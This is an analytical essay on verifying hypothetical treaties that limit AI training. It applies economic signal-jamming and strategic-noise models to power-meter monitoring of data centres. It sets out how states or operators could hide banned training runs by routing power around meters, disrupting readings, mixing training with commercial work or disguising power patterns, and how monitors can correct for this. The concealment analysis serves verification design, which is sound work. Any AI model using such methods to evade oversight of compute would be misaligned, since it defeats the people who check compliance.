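# Signal jamming and strategic noise in monitoring arms control agreements on AI training

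## Monitoring an AI agreement as a problem of inference

An agreement to limit AI training needs a way to check that its parties comply. Checking usually means inferring what a party did from indirect evidence, such as power use, network traffic or logs of chip activity, which that party can often tamper with. Economists use the term signal jamming for hidden tampering of this kind, in which one party spends money or effort to change what an observer sees and therefore concludes. Strategic noise is the uncertainty that remains when someone has deliberately blurred the evidence, or when the observer does not know how much distortion to allow for. Models of signal jamming come from the economics of predatory pricing (selling cheaply to drive out a rival) and of managers' careers, and related models now exist for arms control.

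Suppose a data centre's operator has declared that its chips run a finished AI model to answer customers' requests. The same chips could also train a new model that the agreement bans. The monitor, meaning the state or body that checks compliance, has only one instrument, a meter on the site's power supply. One evening the meter shows 80 megawatts, when the declared business would normally draw about 70. The extra 10 megawatts may come from prohibited training or from high customer demand. The monitor wants to infer x, the power that prohibited training draws, from the reading y = c + x + e, where c is the power that lawful work draws and e is everything else, from meter error to the effect of hot weather on cooling.

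Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is probably difficult to classify what chips are doing from measures such as power consumption when the opponent is a well-resourced state. They are more hopeful if the monitor gets temporary access to the operator's code, because it could then compare later readings with correctly labelled examples.

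No binding international limit on AI training appears to exist as of December 2026, so the agreement in this example is hypothetical. The United States and China have agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries have signed a treaty to create an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), and the White House and leading AI companies have released a voluntary joint commitment (Londono, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,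 2026). Other proposals go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual count of computing work) and ban those above 10²⁴. About 30 existing models had already used more than 10²⁵. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold above which AI safety institutes could pause development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) asks companies to publish audited accounts of how they divide their computing among uses. Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would then have companies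 move computing out of capabilities research, from 66% of the total to 20% in their example, with 51% serving customers. This would increase the amount of lawful work that could conceal a banned run.

### Declared and undeclared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what a monitor would have to check. Under its scheme, organisations would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. A large cluster has thousands of high-end chips, and large-scale use means running that many for months. The monitor then has to verify that the declared uses comply with the rules and that the declarations are complete. For completeness, subgoal 2.A is to verify that nobody makes undeclared large-scale use of a declared cluster, and subgoal 2.B is to verify that there are no undeclared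 clusters, whether inside a known data centre or standing alone.

The data centre with the power meter falls under 2.A if its operator leaves the training run out of the report. If the operator instead logs the run as work for customers, the report is false, and Baker and colleagues would put the case under subgoal 1.A, which concerns the accuracy of declared uses. The distinction hardly matters for a monitor with a power meter, because in both cases it has to decide whether the lawful work explains the reading.

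Scher and Thiergart set a similar goal, checking that known computing is not being used for a large training run, and treat it as a kind of bookkeeping. The site keeps a register of what its chips did, the monitor verifies it, and the site then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The remainder has to be very small. For example, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the monitor can account for 95% of them, the other 5% equals 500 chips running full time. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, those 500 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months.

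At an undeclared site, the monitor has no meter to read and must first find the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities and located those housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They argue that as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of an agreement to become intractable. Control of declared sites should remain feasible for longer, since inspectors who are still unsure can cut the power.

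Declared sites still pose a problem under that argument, because cutting their power also cuts off their customers, and Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that the purpose of verifying chip activity is to let permitted work continue. How much lawful computing an agreement has to sacrifice therefore depends on how well a monitor can tell what a declared site is doing. Signal-jamming models apply mainly to declared sites, where the monitor already has a reading and the dispute is over what produced it.

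The two halves are still linked, because a violator can choose between them. Baker and colleagues reason that a regime's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. If a monitor would catch 90% of hidden runs at declared sites but only 40% of secret clusters, a violator would build a secret cluster, and the regime's overall chance of detection would be about 40%. They add that a violator may accept a greater risk of detection if the alternative is very expensive, and that it may spread small violations over several places, so they suggest tighter thresholds within each subgoal to allow for such spreading. The qualification about expense looks large, because a secret cluster needs smuggled chips and a building and power supply that nobody notices, while a declared data centre already has chips, a building and power.

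### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the monitor sets a rule that turns the power reading into a yes-or-no alarm. Before looking at the reading, the monitor thinks there is a 5% chance that the site is in violation (the prior belief). If there is a violation, the alarm sounds 90% of the time (the detection probability). If there is none, it sounds 10% of the time (the false-alarm rate).

Among 1,000 sites like this one, 50 would be in violation, and the alarm would sound at 45 of them. It would also sound at 95 of the 950 compliant sites. The probability of a violation given an alarm is therefore 45/140, or 32%. Most alarms are false, even though the instrument is right nine times in ten, because compliant sites far outnumber violating ones. Silence is more reliable, because only five of the 860 quiet sites, about 0.6%, are in violation.

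Revising a belief in this way is called Bayesian updating, and it is easiest to follow in odds. The prior odds of a violation are 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability at a violating site to its probability at a compliant one. That ratio is 90% to 10%, or nine, so the odds become 9 to 19. For one alarm to make the monitor 90% sure of a violation, with detection still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

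A 32% chance is too low to justify sanctions but too high to ignore. For such ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, narrow but more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of the cluster, and a partial penalty. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability from 32% to 81% if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. This is the appeal of the six largely independent layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, which range from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. Two power meters on the same cable would not be independent, because a busy evening would set off both.

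The monitor can also change the alarm threshold. Lowering it catches more violations but accuses more innocent parties, and no calculation can determine the right balance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the test-ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have helped settle doubtful cases. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, and in Daley's account each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests.

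### When the violator responds

The rate of violations depends on how the monitor treats alarms, whereas earthquakes occur at the same rate whatever seismologists do. The 5% prior therefore cannot simply be taken from past experience. It has to match what a violator would choose to do given the monitor's policy. Game theorists call a situation an equilibrium when no one can gain by changing only their own strategy and everyone's beliefs match the strategies in use.

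In an example with invented payoffs, a violator gains 10 if the monitor does not investigate and loses 20 if it does, while compliance is worth zero. If the monitor investigates every alarm, a violation leads to an investigation 90% of the time and brings an average loss of 17, so nobody violates. But then every alarm is false, and a monitor that pays for each investigation has no reason to continue. Once it stops, a violation brings a gain of 10 again. Neither investigating every alarm nor investigating none is an equilibrium.

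The stable outcome lies in between. Suppose an investigation costs the monitor 32% of what catching a violation is worth. The monitor is then indifferent about investigating exactly when an alarm has a 32% chance of indicating a real violation, which happens when violations occur 5% of the time. The violator is indifferent about violating when the monitor investigates about 37% of alarms, because the expected gain from a violation then equals the expected loss. At those two rates, neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

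Suppose a better instrument cuts the monitor's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%. In this equilibrium, violations fall from 5% to about 0.5%, but each alarm still carries a 32% chance of violation, because that is the point at which investigating stops being worthwhile. Someone who judged the instrument by the share of its alarms that proved genuine would therefore miss the improvement.

### Hidden actions, and open ones

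In that example the violator can only decide whether to train, but a real one could also interfere with the reading in four ways.

An operator can shift the meter reading by drawing some of its electricity from a source the meter does not cover. The meter then shows y = c + x − s + e, where s is the size of the shift. This is signal jamming in the strict sense, and it has a precedent in nuclear testing. Daley describes cavity decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. A monitor that can work out s can add it back. A monitor that doesn't notice the shift will mainly err by trusting the absence of an alarm too much. If shifting cuts the chance of detecting a violation from 90% to 60% in the earlier example, the chance that a site that raises no alarm is in violation rises from 0.6% to 2.3%, but the monitor still believes it is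 0.6%.

A downward shift in the reading does more lasting damage when the monitor cannot predict its size. Hiding takes money, time or computing that could have been used for something else, and how much it takes may differ between operators in ways the monitor cannot observe. The monitor then knows that the reading is probably too low, but not by how much. If it knows the typical shift, it can add that back and be right on average across many sites. It cannot correct for the difference between one operator's shift and the typical one, and this difference, called strategic noise, acts as a further source of error.

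Disruption is a cruder method in which the violator makes the reading random, with no connection to x. An alarm is then as likely from a compliant site as from a violator, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1 and the monitor's estimate of the probability of a violation stays at its initial 5%.

With commercial cover, by contrast, the meter can be accurate. The violator mixes prohibited training with lawful work that produces similar readings, so the monitor learns the true total, c + x, but not c or x separately. This is possible because, as Daley notes, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Unlike with the other three methods, a violator may be able to hide at a profit, because lawful computing earns money.

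All four depend on the monitor not seeing the act itself, unlike signalling, in which an informed party does something openly to reveal what type it is. An operator that invites inspectors to re-run its recorded workloads is signalling. The offer is little burden to an honest operator but would expose a dishonest one, so the monitor can learn from the offer alone. The monitor can also draw conclusions from a refusal of access, which is equally open. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, and MIRI's draft would shut any facility whose chips the monitor could not verify. But refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because a compliant state may also turn inspectors away to protect military or commercial secrets.

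If the monitor can see that someone has sabotaged a meter, it can treat the disruption as a refusal. Disruption works as a hidden action only while an ordinary fault is a believable explanation, so a violator who relies on it needs meters that sometimes fail on their own.

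## Theory of secretly shifting what an observer sees

A monitor correcting for power that bypasses its meter would usually have to estimate the amount from what the operator stood to gain by hiding it. Economists have modelled this kind of estimation for firms trying to drive out rivals and for managers trying to impress employers. In their simplest models, the observer expects the tampering, corrects for it, and learns as much as it would have from an honest reading. Whether a monitor of AI training could rely on the same result depends largely on what the violator knows and has at stake.

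### Price cuts that a rival cannot see

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, consider a firm that has just entered a market and does not know how profitable it will be there. Rasmusen (1997), in *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing*, describes the unknown in their model as the entrant's fixed cost, which does not depend on how much it sells. The established firm (the incumbent) does not know this cost either.

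The entrant trades for a while, then uses its profit to decide whether to stay. Low profit suggests that its costs are too high, but profit also depends on how hard the incumbent competes, which the entrant cannot observe. The incumbent therefore has a reason to give up some profit by competing harder than it otherwise would, hoping that the entrant will blame its own costs and leave. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, describes secret discounts as one way of doing this. The entrant sees weak sales and concludes that customers do not want its product.

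But the entrant knows the incumbent has this motive, so it can work out how large a discount the incumbent would find worthwhile and allow for it. Suppose a normal year would bring the entrant a profit of 2 million dollars, but the hidden discounts cost it 3 million, so it loses 1 million in its first year. If it expects discounts of that size, it adds 3 million back, concludes that a normal year would bring 2 million, and stays. Without the discounts it would have seen a profit of 2 million and also stayed, so the discounts have no effect on exit.

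The discounts do affect entry. Suppose that setting up costs a new firm 3 million and that it expects to earn about 2 million a year for two years. Without discounts, it would earn 4 million, more than enough to cover the setup cost. If the incumbent offered discounts in the first year, the new firm would earn only 1 million in total, so it would not enter. The incumbent would protect its market without deceiving anyone.

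The incumbent has to keep cutting prices, even though the discounts don't fool the entrant, because stopping would make the entrant too optimistic. If the incumbent stopped while the entrant still expected discounts, the entrant would add 3 million to an undistorted profit of 2 million and think the market was worth 5 million a year.

Several models produce this result. *Signal-jamming in the Frequency Domain* (Taub, 2023) summarises a group of early two-period models in which no firm knows demand or costs at the start. Firms overproduce in the first period to make the market look poor, but their rivals still learn the exact truth by the second period.

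In one older explanation of predatory pricing, the incumbent fights a rival to build a reputation for fighting, so that others stay away. In another, it cuts its price to signal something it knows, such as that its own costs are low. Both require the rival to notice the low price and draw a conclusion about the incumbent. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, by contrast, the incumbent's characteristics are common knowledge and the entrant is trying to learn about itself. Rasmusen points out that this avoids the long-standing problem of explaining why anyone should believe a threat to keep prices ruinously low. An incumbent that jams makes no threat, and the entrant judges the market by its own poor results.

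The effects on exit and entry can nevertheless be the same. Roberts (1986) models a predator that has private information about market conditions and signals it through its price. In a separating equilibrium, the predator sets a different price for each market condition, so the rival can infer the condition and exits no more often than it would with full information. The expectation of predation may still reduce entry.

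Bolton and colleagues also describe an incumbent that openly cuts its price while a rival is testing a new product. The rival knows about the cut but never finds out how the product would sell under normal conditions. This would be like an operator in a monitoring agreement visibly breaking its own meter.

### How far to push the reading

Fudenberg and Tirole's account explains why someone would distort a reading, and economist Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers gives a formula for how much they would distort it. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) restates Holmström's model and corrects several errors in it.

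A manager produces output y = η + a + ε, where η is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Employers see output but not its three parts. Neither side knows the manager's ability at the outset, and both hold the same belief about it. Employers pay each period's wage in advance and set it equal to the output they expect, so the manager's only reason to work hard is to look able and earn more later.

Suppose employers expect effort a\*. They subtract it from output, which leaves z = y − a\*. If their expectation is right, z is ability plus luck. They then revise their estimate of ability:

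new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × z, where w = V / (V + N).

V is the variance of employers' initial belief about the manager's ability, which measures their uncertainty, and N is the variance of luck. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when employers know little about the manager and output is a reliable guide to ability, and close to 0 when they already know the manager well or output depends mostly on luck.

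One more unit of effort raises z by one unit and the estimate by w. If a one-unit rise in the estimate is worth S to the manager (the stake), the benefit of an extra unit of effort is S × w. The manager works up to the point where the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of the last unit, equals that benefit:

marginal cost of effort = S × w.

Employers can do the same calculation, so they subtract the amount of effort the manager actually makes. The effort does not improve the manager's reputation, but reducing it would hurt that reputation, because employers would mistake the lower output for lower ability.

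If a worker's ability never changes, employers learn more about it from each year's output, so they give less weight to the next year's output and the worker's effort declines towards zero. But employers never finish learning about an ability that drifts from year to year, and under Heinsalu's conditions the weight and the effort then settle at positive levels.

Over a whole career, S × w becomes a sum of the effects on all future wages, and Heinsalu finds the errors in this sum. Holmström's formula for fixed ability started the sum in the current period, although employers have already set that period's wage. The mistake can be large: with V = 4 and N = 1, the formula implies that a unit of effort raises the current wage by four units, before anyone has seen the result. The correct first effect is 0.8, one period later. A second formula, for drifting ability, had one factor too many in a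 product. Holmström's long-run result for that case was right, but it did not follow from the formula as printed.

Heinsalu also adds conditions on the cost of effort, for example that the first unit costs almost nothing and that the marginal cost eventually rises without limit. If a manager values the distant future as much as the present, total utility is infinite, so some comparisons in the original have no definite answer. None of this changes the qualitative results.

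### The same calculation for a power meter

To apply the formula to monitoring, suppose the monitor already knows how much power the lawful work draws and has subtracted it. The remaining reading is y = x − b + e, where x is the power used for prohibited training, b is the amount the operator hides and e is noise. Hiding b megawatts lowers the operator's payoff by b²/2, so each further megawatt is harder to hide than the last. The stake is 1, so each megawatt added to the monitor's estimate lowers the payoff by 1. These numbers are illustrative.

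Hiding one more megawatt lowers the estimate by w, which benefits the operator by w, and has a marginal cost of b. The operator therefore hides b = w megawatts. If the monitor's initial belief about x has a variance of 4 and the meter's noise has a variance of 1, then w = 4/5 and the operator hides 0.8 megawatts. If the noise has a variance of 4 instead, w falls to 0.5 and the operator hides 0.5 megawatts.

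| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reading (w) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Power hidden (b) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hiding cost (b²/2) | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| Monitor's remaining variance, with hiding | 0.8 | 2 |
| Monitor's remaining variance, without hiding | 0.8 | 2 |
| Rise in the estimate if the operator alone stops hiding | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Suppose the monitor's initial estimate is 10 megawatts, the truth is 12 and the noise happens to be zero. With the better meter, the operator hides 0.8, so the reading is 11.2. The monitor adds the 0.8 back to get 12, then moves its estimate 80% of the way from 10 to 12, to 11.6. If the operator had hidden nothing and the monitor had known this, the reading would have been 12 and the estimate would still have been 11.6. The monitor's uncertainty is the same in both cases because adding a known number to a reading does not make it noisier.

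The operator has spent 0.32 on hiding and gained nothing. If it stopped hiding on its own, the monitor would still add 0.8 to the reading, and the estimate would rise by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The operator would save 0.32 but lose 0.64 through the higher estimate. It would be better off with a tamper-proof meter and would pay up to 0.32 for one, provided the monitor knew the meter was secure and stopped correcting the reading.

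The operator distorts the readings of a better meter more, because the monitor gives them more weight. Reducing the noise variance from 4 to 1 raises the hidden power from 0.5 to 0.8 megawatts and more than doubles the waste. The monitor is still better off, since its remaining variance falls from 2 to 0.8. The weight w cannot exceed 1 however good the meter is, so with this stake and these costs the operator never hides more than one megawatt.

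Repeated readings reduce the incentive to hide power if x stays the same. With the better meter, the monitor gives the first reading a weight of 0.8, the second 0.44 and the third 0.31. If each reading matters to the operator only through the next estimate, the amount of hidden power falls as the weight does. But if x changes from month to month, as it would when runs start and stop, the monitor has to keep learning and the incentive never disappears. For example, if the monthly change has a variance of 1, equal to that of the noise, the weight settles at about 0.62.

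The model implies that tamper-resistant seals are worthless to the monitor. Few inspectors would accept that, so a monitor should be cautious about applying the model to arms control. Suppose seals double the cost of hiding any given amount. The operator then hides 0.4 megawatts instead of 0.8, and the monitor adds back 0.4 instead of 0.8. The monitor's estimate is no more accurate than before, and only the operator saves, because its wasted spending falls from 0.32 to 0.16. This result depends on the assumption that the monitor knows exactly what hiding costs and what the operator has at stake, and so always corrects by the right amount. When the monitor does not know the operator's motives, its correction can be wrong, and seals can make its estimate more accurate by reducing how much the operator hides.

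### When the jammer knows the truth

The results above might not hold for a violator, because it decides how much to train and therefore knows x. By contrast, the manager in Holmström's model knows no more about their own ability than employers do, and the incumbent in Fudenberg and Tirole's model does not know the entrant's costs.

This makes no difference in the power-meter example, because hiding another megawatt lowers the estimate by w and costs the same whether x is 2 or 20. Violators of every size therefore hide 0.8 megawatts, the monitor adds 0.8 back, and the numbers in the table don't change.

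The results also hold if the violator takes the meter into account when choosing x. Suppose training is worth v·x − x²/2 to it, where only the violator knows v, and the monitor's uncertainty about v has a variance of 4. Each megawatt of training adds w to the monitor's estimate, so the violator chooses x = v − w. It cuts its training by 0.8 megawatts under the better meter and by 0.5 under the worse one. A better meter therefore deters more training, even though it also leads to more tampering.

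It matters that every violator has the same incentive to hide. Suppose instead that the stake grows with the programme, because a larger run is worth more to protect. Let the stake be x/2 and take x as given. The violator now hides b = w·x/2. In equilibrium the monitor's weight on the reading is 1, so the violator hides half of whatever it trains, and the better meter shows 0.5x plus noise. The monitor can double the reading to get x right on average, but this also doubles the noise, raising its variance from 1 to 4. The remaining variance is 2 instead of 0.8. With no tampering, the worse meter would also have given 2.

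The monitor loses information because violators with more to hide also hide more, which shrinks the differences it is trying to measure. Higher stakes alone would not cause this loss. If x averages 10, the stake averages 5, and if the stake were fixed at 5, every violator would hide 4 megawatts and the monitor would add back all 4 with no loss of accuracy.

Rasmusen's model is an extreme version of this, in which the incumbent knows whether a market is small, with room for one firm, or large, with room for two. A potential rival sees only the incumbent's revenue in the first period, and then decides whether to enter or stay out.

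Suppose each firm pays 10 per period to operate. If two firms share the market, each takes in 12 when the market is large and 8 when it is small, so a second firm gains 2 in a large market and loses 2 in a small one. An incumbent alone takes in 24 in a large market and 16 in a small one. In a large market, it can hold its first-period revenue down to 16 to make the market look small. This costs it 8, but if it keeps the rival out, the incumbent takes in 24 instead of 12 in the second period, a gain of 12.

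The outcome depends on how common small markets are. If 60% are small, an incumbent in a large market always jams. The rival sees a revenue of 16 everywhere and learns nothing from it. It stays out because it would lose 0.4 on average by entering, and so it misses every large market. The rival knows that incumbents jam, but it can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to the revenue it sees, because only incumbents in large markets jam.

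When only 25% of markets are small, the rival would enter after seeing a revenue of 16 if every incumbent in a large market jammed. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. An incumbent in a large market jams a third of the time, and a rival that sees a revenue of 16 enters a third of the time. At those rates, a revenue of 16 is equally likely to come from a small market or a large one, so the rival is indifferent about entering. The rival mistakenly stays out of 22% of the large markets and enters a third of the small ones, where both firms then lose money.

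A third outcome appears when being alone in the market is worth even more, say three times the shared revenue. An incumbent in a small market may then cut its own revenue so low that no incumbent in a large market could match it. In Rasmusen's words, it is "signalling that it is not signal jamming". If no such level exists, incumbents in large markets would copy the cut, and the equilibrium would go back to random jamming.

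The parallel with monitoring is close, though not exact. A small market corresponds to a compliant site, a large one to a violation, and the rival's decision to enter to the monitor's decision to investigate. A monitor that initially believes only 5% of sites are in violation is like a rival that expects most markets to be small. If violators can make their readings look like those of compliant sites without giving up too much, they will always do so, and this monitor will have no reason to investigate. A more suspicious monitor will investigate some compliant sites by mistake. A compliant operator could respond by doing something that no violator would find worth copying, such as leaving most of its chips switched off under seal.

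Rasmusen's model leaves out noise, since the incumbent chooses exactly what the rival sees. Chance also determines the size of the market, whereas a violator decides whether to train. Some economists would not call this signal jamming, because they reserve the term for models in which both sides are equally ignorant or the reading is noisy. More importantly, the model assumes that the incumbent jams in only one state. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, an experimental study, makes the same assumption, and its incumbent may jam when demand is high.

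With this change, jamming still costs money, and honest parties still suffer from being suspected, as the incumbents in small markets do when a rival enters by mistake. But the observer is no longer as well informed as it would have been without jamming, and incumbents can now gain from jamming on average. With 60% of markets small, the possibility of jamming raises an incumbent's average profit over the two periods by 1.6, compared with a world where the rival could see the size of the market. With 25% small, it lowers the average by about 0.7, because suspicion costs the honest incumbents more than jamming earns the others.

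Compliant operators raise a similar problem for the power-meter example. Taken literally, the example implies that an operator with nothing to hide would also divert 0.8 megawatts past the meter, because the monitor was going to add 0.8 back. Some operators might do so, for the same reason that a manager works hard in Holmström's model. But tampering with a treaty instrument is itself a violation, and a compliant state would probably refrain. Some sites would then have shifted their readings and others would not, so any single correction would be wrong for one group or the other.

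### Disguising a pattern over time

A meter also records power use over months, and the pattern may reveal more than the average. A long training run might draw steady power for weeks, while the power used to serve customers' requests rises and falls with the time of day. A violator would then want to disguise the pattern as well as the total.

Taub analyses this problem for two competing firms that face changing demand. Some changes are public, and each firm also sees some that its rival does not. Both see the market price only through noise, and each tries to work out from past prices what the other knows. To make this harder, firms produce more than they otherwise would in response to public changes, which lowers the price and makes demand look weaker. As in the power-meter example, they do this more when the price is less noisy and the rival can learn more from it.

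Now suppose that private changes in demand last for several periods, while public ones last for only one. A firm that responded separately to each would reveal its private information, because its rival could attribute any lasting pattern in prices to that information. Taub proves that the firm's direct response to public changes then also lasts for several periods, although the changes are brief. In a numerical example, half of each private change carries over to the next period. The main component of the firm's response to private changes carries over at a rate of about 0.46, as does one component of its response to public changes. If private changes are also brief, the firm has no lasting pattern to disguise, and it responds to public changes in proportion to their size.

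The disguise is less complete once firms' reactions to the price are included. In the same numerical example, the response of a firm's total output to a public change tends to reverse from one period to the next. Much of the lasting effect appears in firms' reactions to noise, which they partly mistake for information.

A violator that followed this logic would run its customers' work in long, steady blocks, so that steady power use was no longer a sign of training. A monitor that corrected only the average reading would not notice. But in Taub's model, such disguise mostly delays discovery. The rival gradually learns the lasting part of what a firm knows and acts on it, and the firm cuts back its own response. The exact rates of learning would not apply to a monitor, because it does not compete with the site it watches, but a training run that lasts months would still give it more to learn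 from than one that lasts days.

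## Theory of distortion that an observer cannot subtract

A monitor can work out how much power use an operator is hiding, and add it back, if it knows what the operator gains from hiding it and how difficult and risky hiding it would be. A government will rarely know either of these things about a foreign data centre. One site may have generators that its meter does not cover, while another would have to lay a cable in secret, and some governments fear exposure much more than others. The same correction will therefore not be right for every site.

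### Managers with private motives

Accounting researchers have studied this problem in company earnings reports. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) consider a manager who sees a firm's earnings and then publishes a report that may misstate them. Investors see only the report and set the share price equal to what they expect the firm to be worth based on it. Misstating earnings by b costs the manager cb²/2, and investors know c. The manager also gains g for every unit the price rises, but only the manager knows g. For example, g might be large for a manager about to sell shares and small for one who plans to keep them.

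If each extra unit of reported earnings raises the price by w, the manager inflates the report until the marginal cost, cb, equals the marginal gain, gw, so the bias is b = gw/c. Investors cannot adjust perfectly for this bias because they don't know g (Nguyen, *Reporting Bias*, lecture slides on the model, 2015). They can subtract only the average bias, and the rest acts as noise. Fischer and Verrecchia find that a report tells investors less when c is lower and when investors are less sure of the manager's objective.

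According to *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019), managers bias their reports more when investors know more about the managers' incentives, because the price then reacts more strongly to the report. A monitor that gathered good intelligence on operators' motives should therefore expect more tampering on average, even as its estimates improved.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe the same difficulty in more general terms. Each agent has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which is how easily it can push the action up. The observer sees one number that depends on both. When the stakes rise, or the action becomes easier to manipulate, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019),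 uses a school test as one example. A college wants to know a student's aptitude, but the score also reflects how much coaching the student could get.

### A meter and a private skill at hiding

The power-meter example shows this mechanism with two changes. To isolate the effect, suppose the meter has no noise of its own, so it shows y = x − b, and hiding b megawatts now lowers the operator's payoff by b²/(2k). Only the operator knows k, its ability to hide power use. Each megawatt the monitor adds to its estimate lowers the operator's payoff by κ, the stake.

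As before, the operator hides power until the marginal cost, now b/k, equals the benefit, κw, where w is the weight on the reading. It therefore chooses

b = k·κ·w.

Now suppose that x and k vary independently across operators. The variance of the readings is var x + κ²w²·var k, and only the first part comes from training. The best weight is that part's share of the total:

w = var x / (var x + κ²w²·var k), or, rearranged, w + κ²(var k / var x)w³ = 1.

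The weight appears on both sides because the monitor and the operators respond to each other. The more the monitor trusts the meter, the more reason operators have to tamper with it, which makes it less trustworthy. The left side of the rearranged equation grows with w, so exactly one weight satisfies it. If every operator had the same k, var k would be zero, w would be 1, and the monitor would learn x exactly.

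For example, suppose both variances are 1, x averages 10, and k averages 3. With these variances, the share of the monitor's initial uncertainty that remains after the reading is 1 − w.

| Stake (κ) | Weight on the reading (w) | Average power hidden | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 80% |

With a stake of 1, an operator with average skill that trains with 10 megawatts hides 2.05 megawatts and shows 7.95. A more skilled operator, with k = 4, could train with 10.68 megawatts, hide 2.73 and also show 7.95. The monitor adds back the average of 2.05 and estimates 10 megawatts for both, which is correct for the first operator but too low for the second.

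Higher stakes make the same meter less informative. When the stake triples from 1 to 3, the remaining uncertainty nearly doubles, from 32% to 60%. The observer gives the reading less weight, which restrains hiding, but not enough to offset the larger stake. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, proves that the loss grows with the stake in a broader model with several readings, and credits the result for one reading to Fischer and Verrecchia and to Frankel and Kartik. In an arms agreement, heavier penalties for suspected violators therefore make the evidence for those penalties less informative, whether or not they deter training.

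In the formula, how much the operator hides depends only on the product of k and κ, so uncertainty about its motives has the same effect as uncertainty about its costs. A monitor that doesn't know how much a government fears exposure faces the same problem as one that doesn't know how many generators the government has. Inspecting a site for spare generators would reduce the uncertainty about costs but not about motives.

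*Muddled Information* also implies that showing an agent's action to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. Suppose the monitor shares its meter readings with a second government, whose suspicion harms the operator as much as the monitor's does. The stake doubles from 1 to 2, and each government is left with 50% of its initial uncertainty, compared with 32% for the monitor if it had not shared the readings.

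Tamper-resistant seals help the monitor when it does not know the operator's motives, whereas they only save the operator money when it does. With a stake of 10, seals that make hiding five times as costly cut the average hidden power from 6 megawatts to 3 and the remaining uncertainty from 80% to 50%. The operator's average spending on hiding still rises from 6 to 7.5, because the monitor gives the sealed meter more than twice as much weight. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* contains a related result for wages and credit terms, where making a metric partly harder to game increases gaming if gameable variation dominates the metric. The effect disappears when the metric allocates a fixed number of places by rank. An inspectorate that could visit only the ten most suspicious sites each year would be closer to this fixed-places case. A rise in spending on concealment does not prove that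 a monitor's seals have failed.

### Trusting the meter less on purpose

The weight of 0.68 is the monitor's best response to the readings that operators produce at that weight, but the monitor would do better to announce a lower weight in advance and keep to it. Frankel and Kartik compare the two approaches, and in the case that matches the table's first row, the best weight to commit to is 0.59.

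The argument starts with a small reduction in the weight from 0.68. Because 0.68 already makes the best use of the readings, a slightly lower weight barely reduces accuracy. But operators hide less when the monitor gives the readings less weight, which makes the readings noticeably more informative. The monitor should keep reducing the weight until a further reduction would lose as much accuracy from ignoring good data as it would gain from cleaner data. In the illustration, the average squared error falls from 32% of the initial variance to 29%. With a stake of 3, it falls from 60% to 56%.

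That improvement is modest, and to get it the monitor would have to keep the weight at 0.59 even though the best weight, once operators have responded, would be about 0.74. A monitor free to reinterpret the data would raise the weight, operators would anticipate this, and the weight would return to 0.68. A treaty could commit the monitor to the lower weight by fixing the formula that turns readings into findings. Governments that each drew their own conclusions probably could not make that commitment, for the same reason Frankel and Kartik give for banks in a competitive market, where a bank that deliberately underused credit data would only put itself at a disadvantage.

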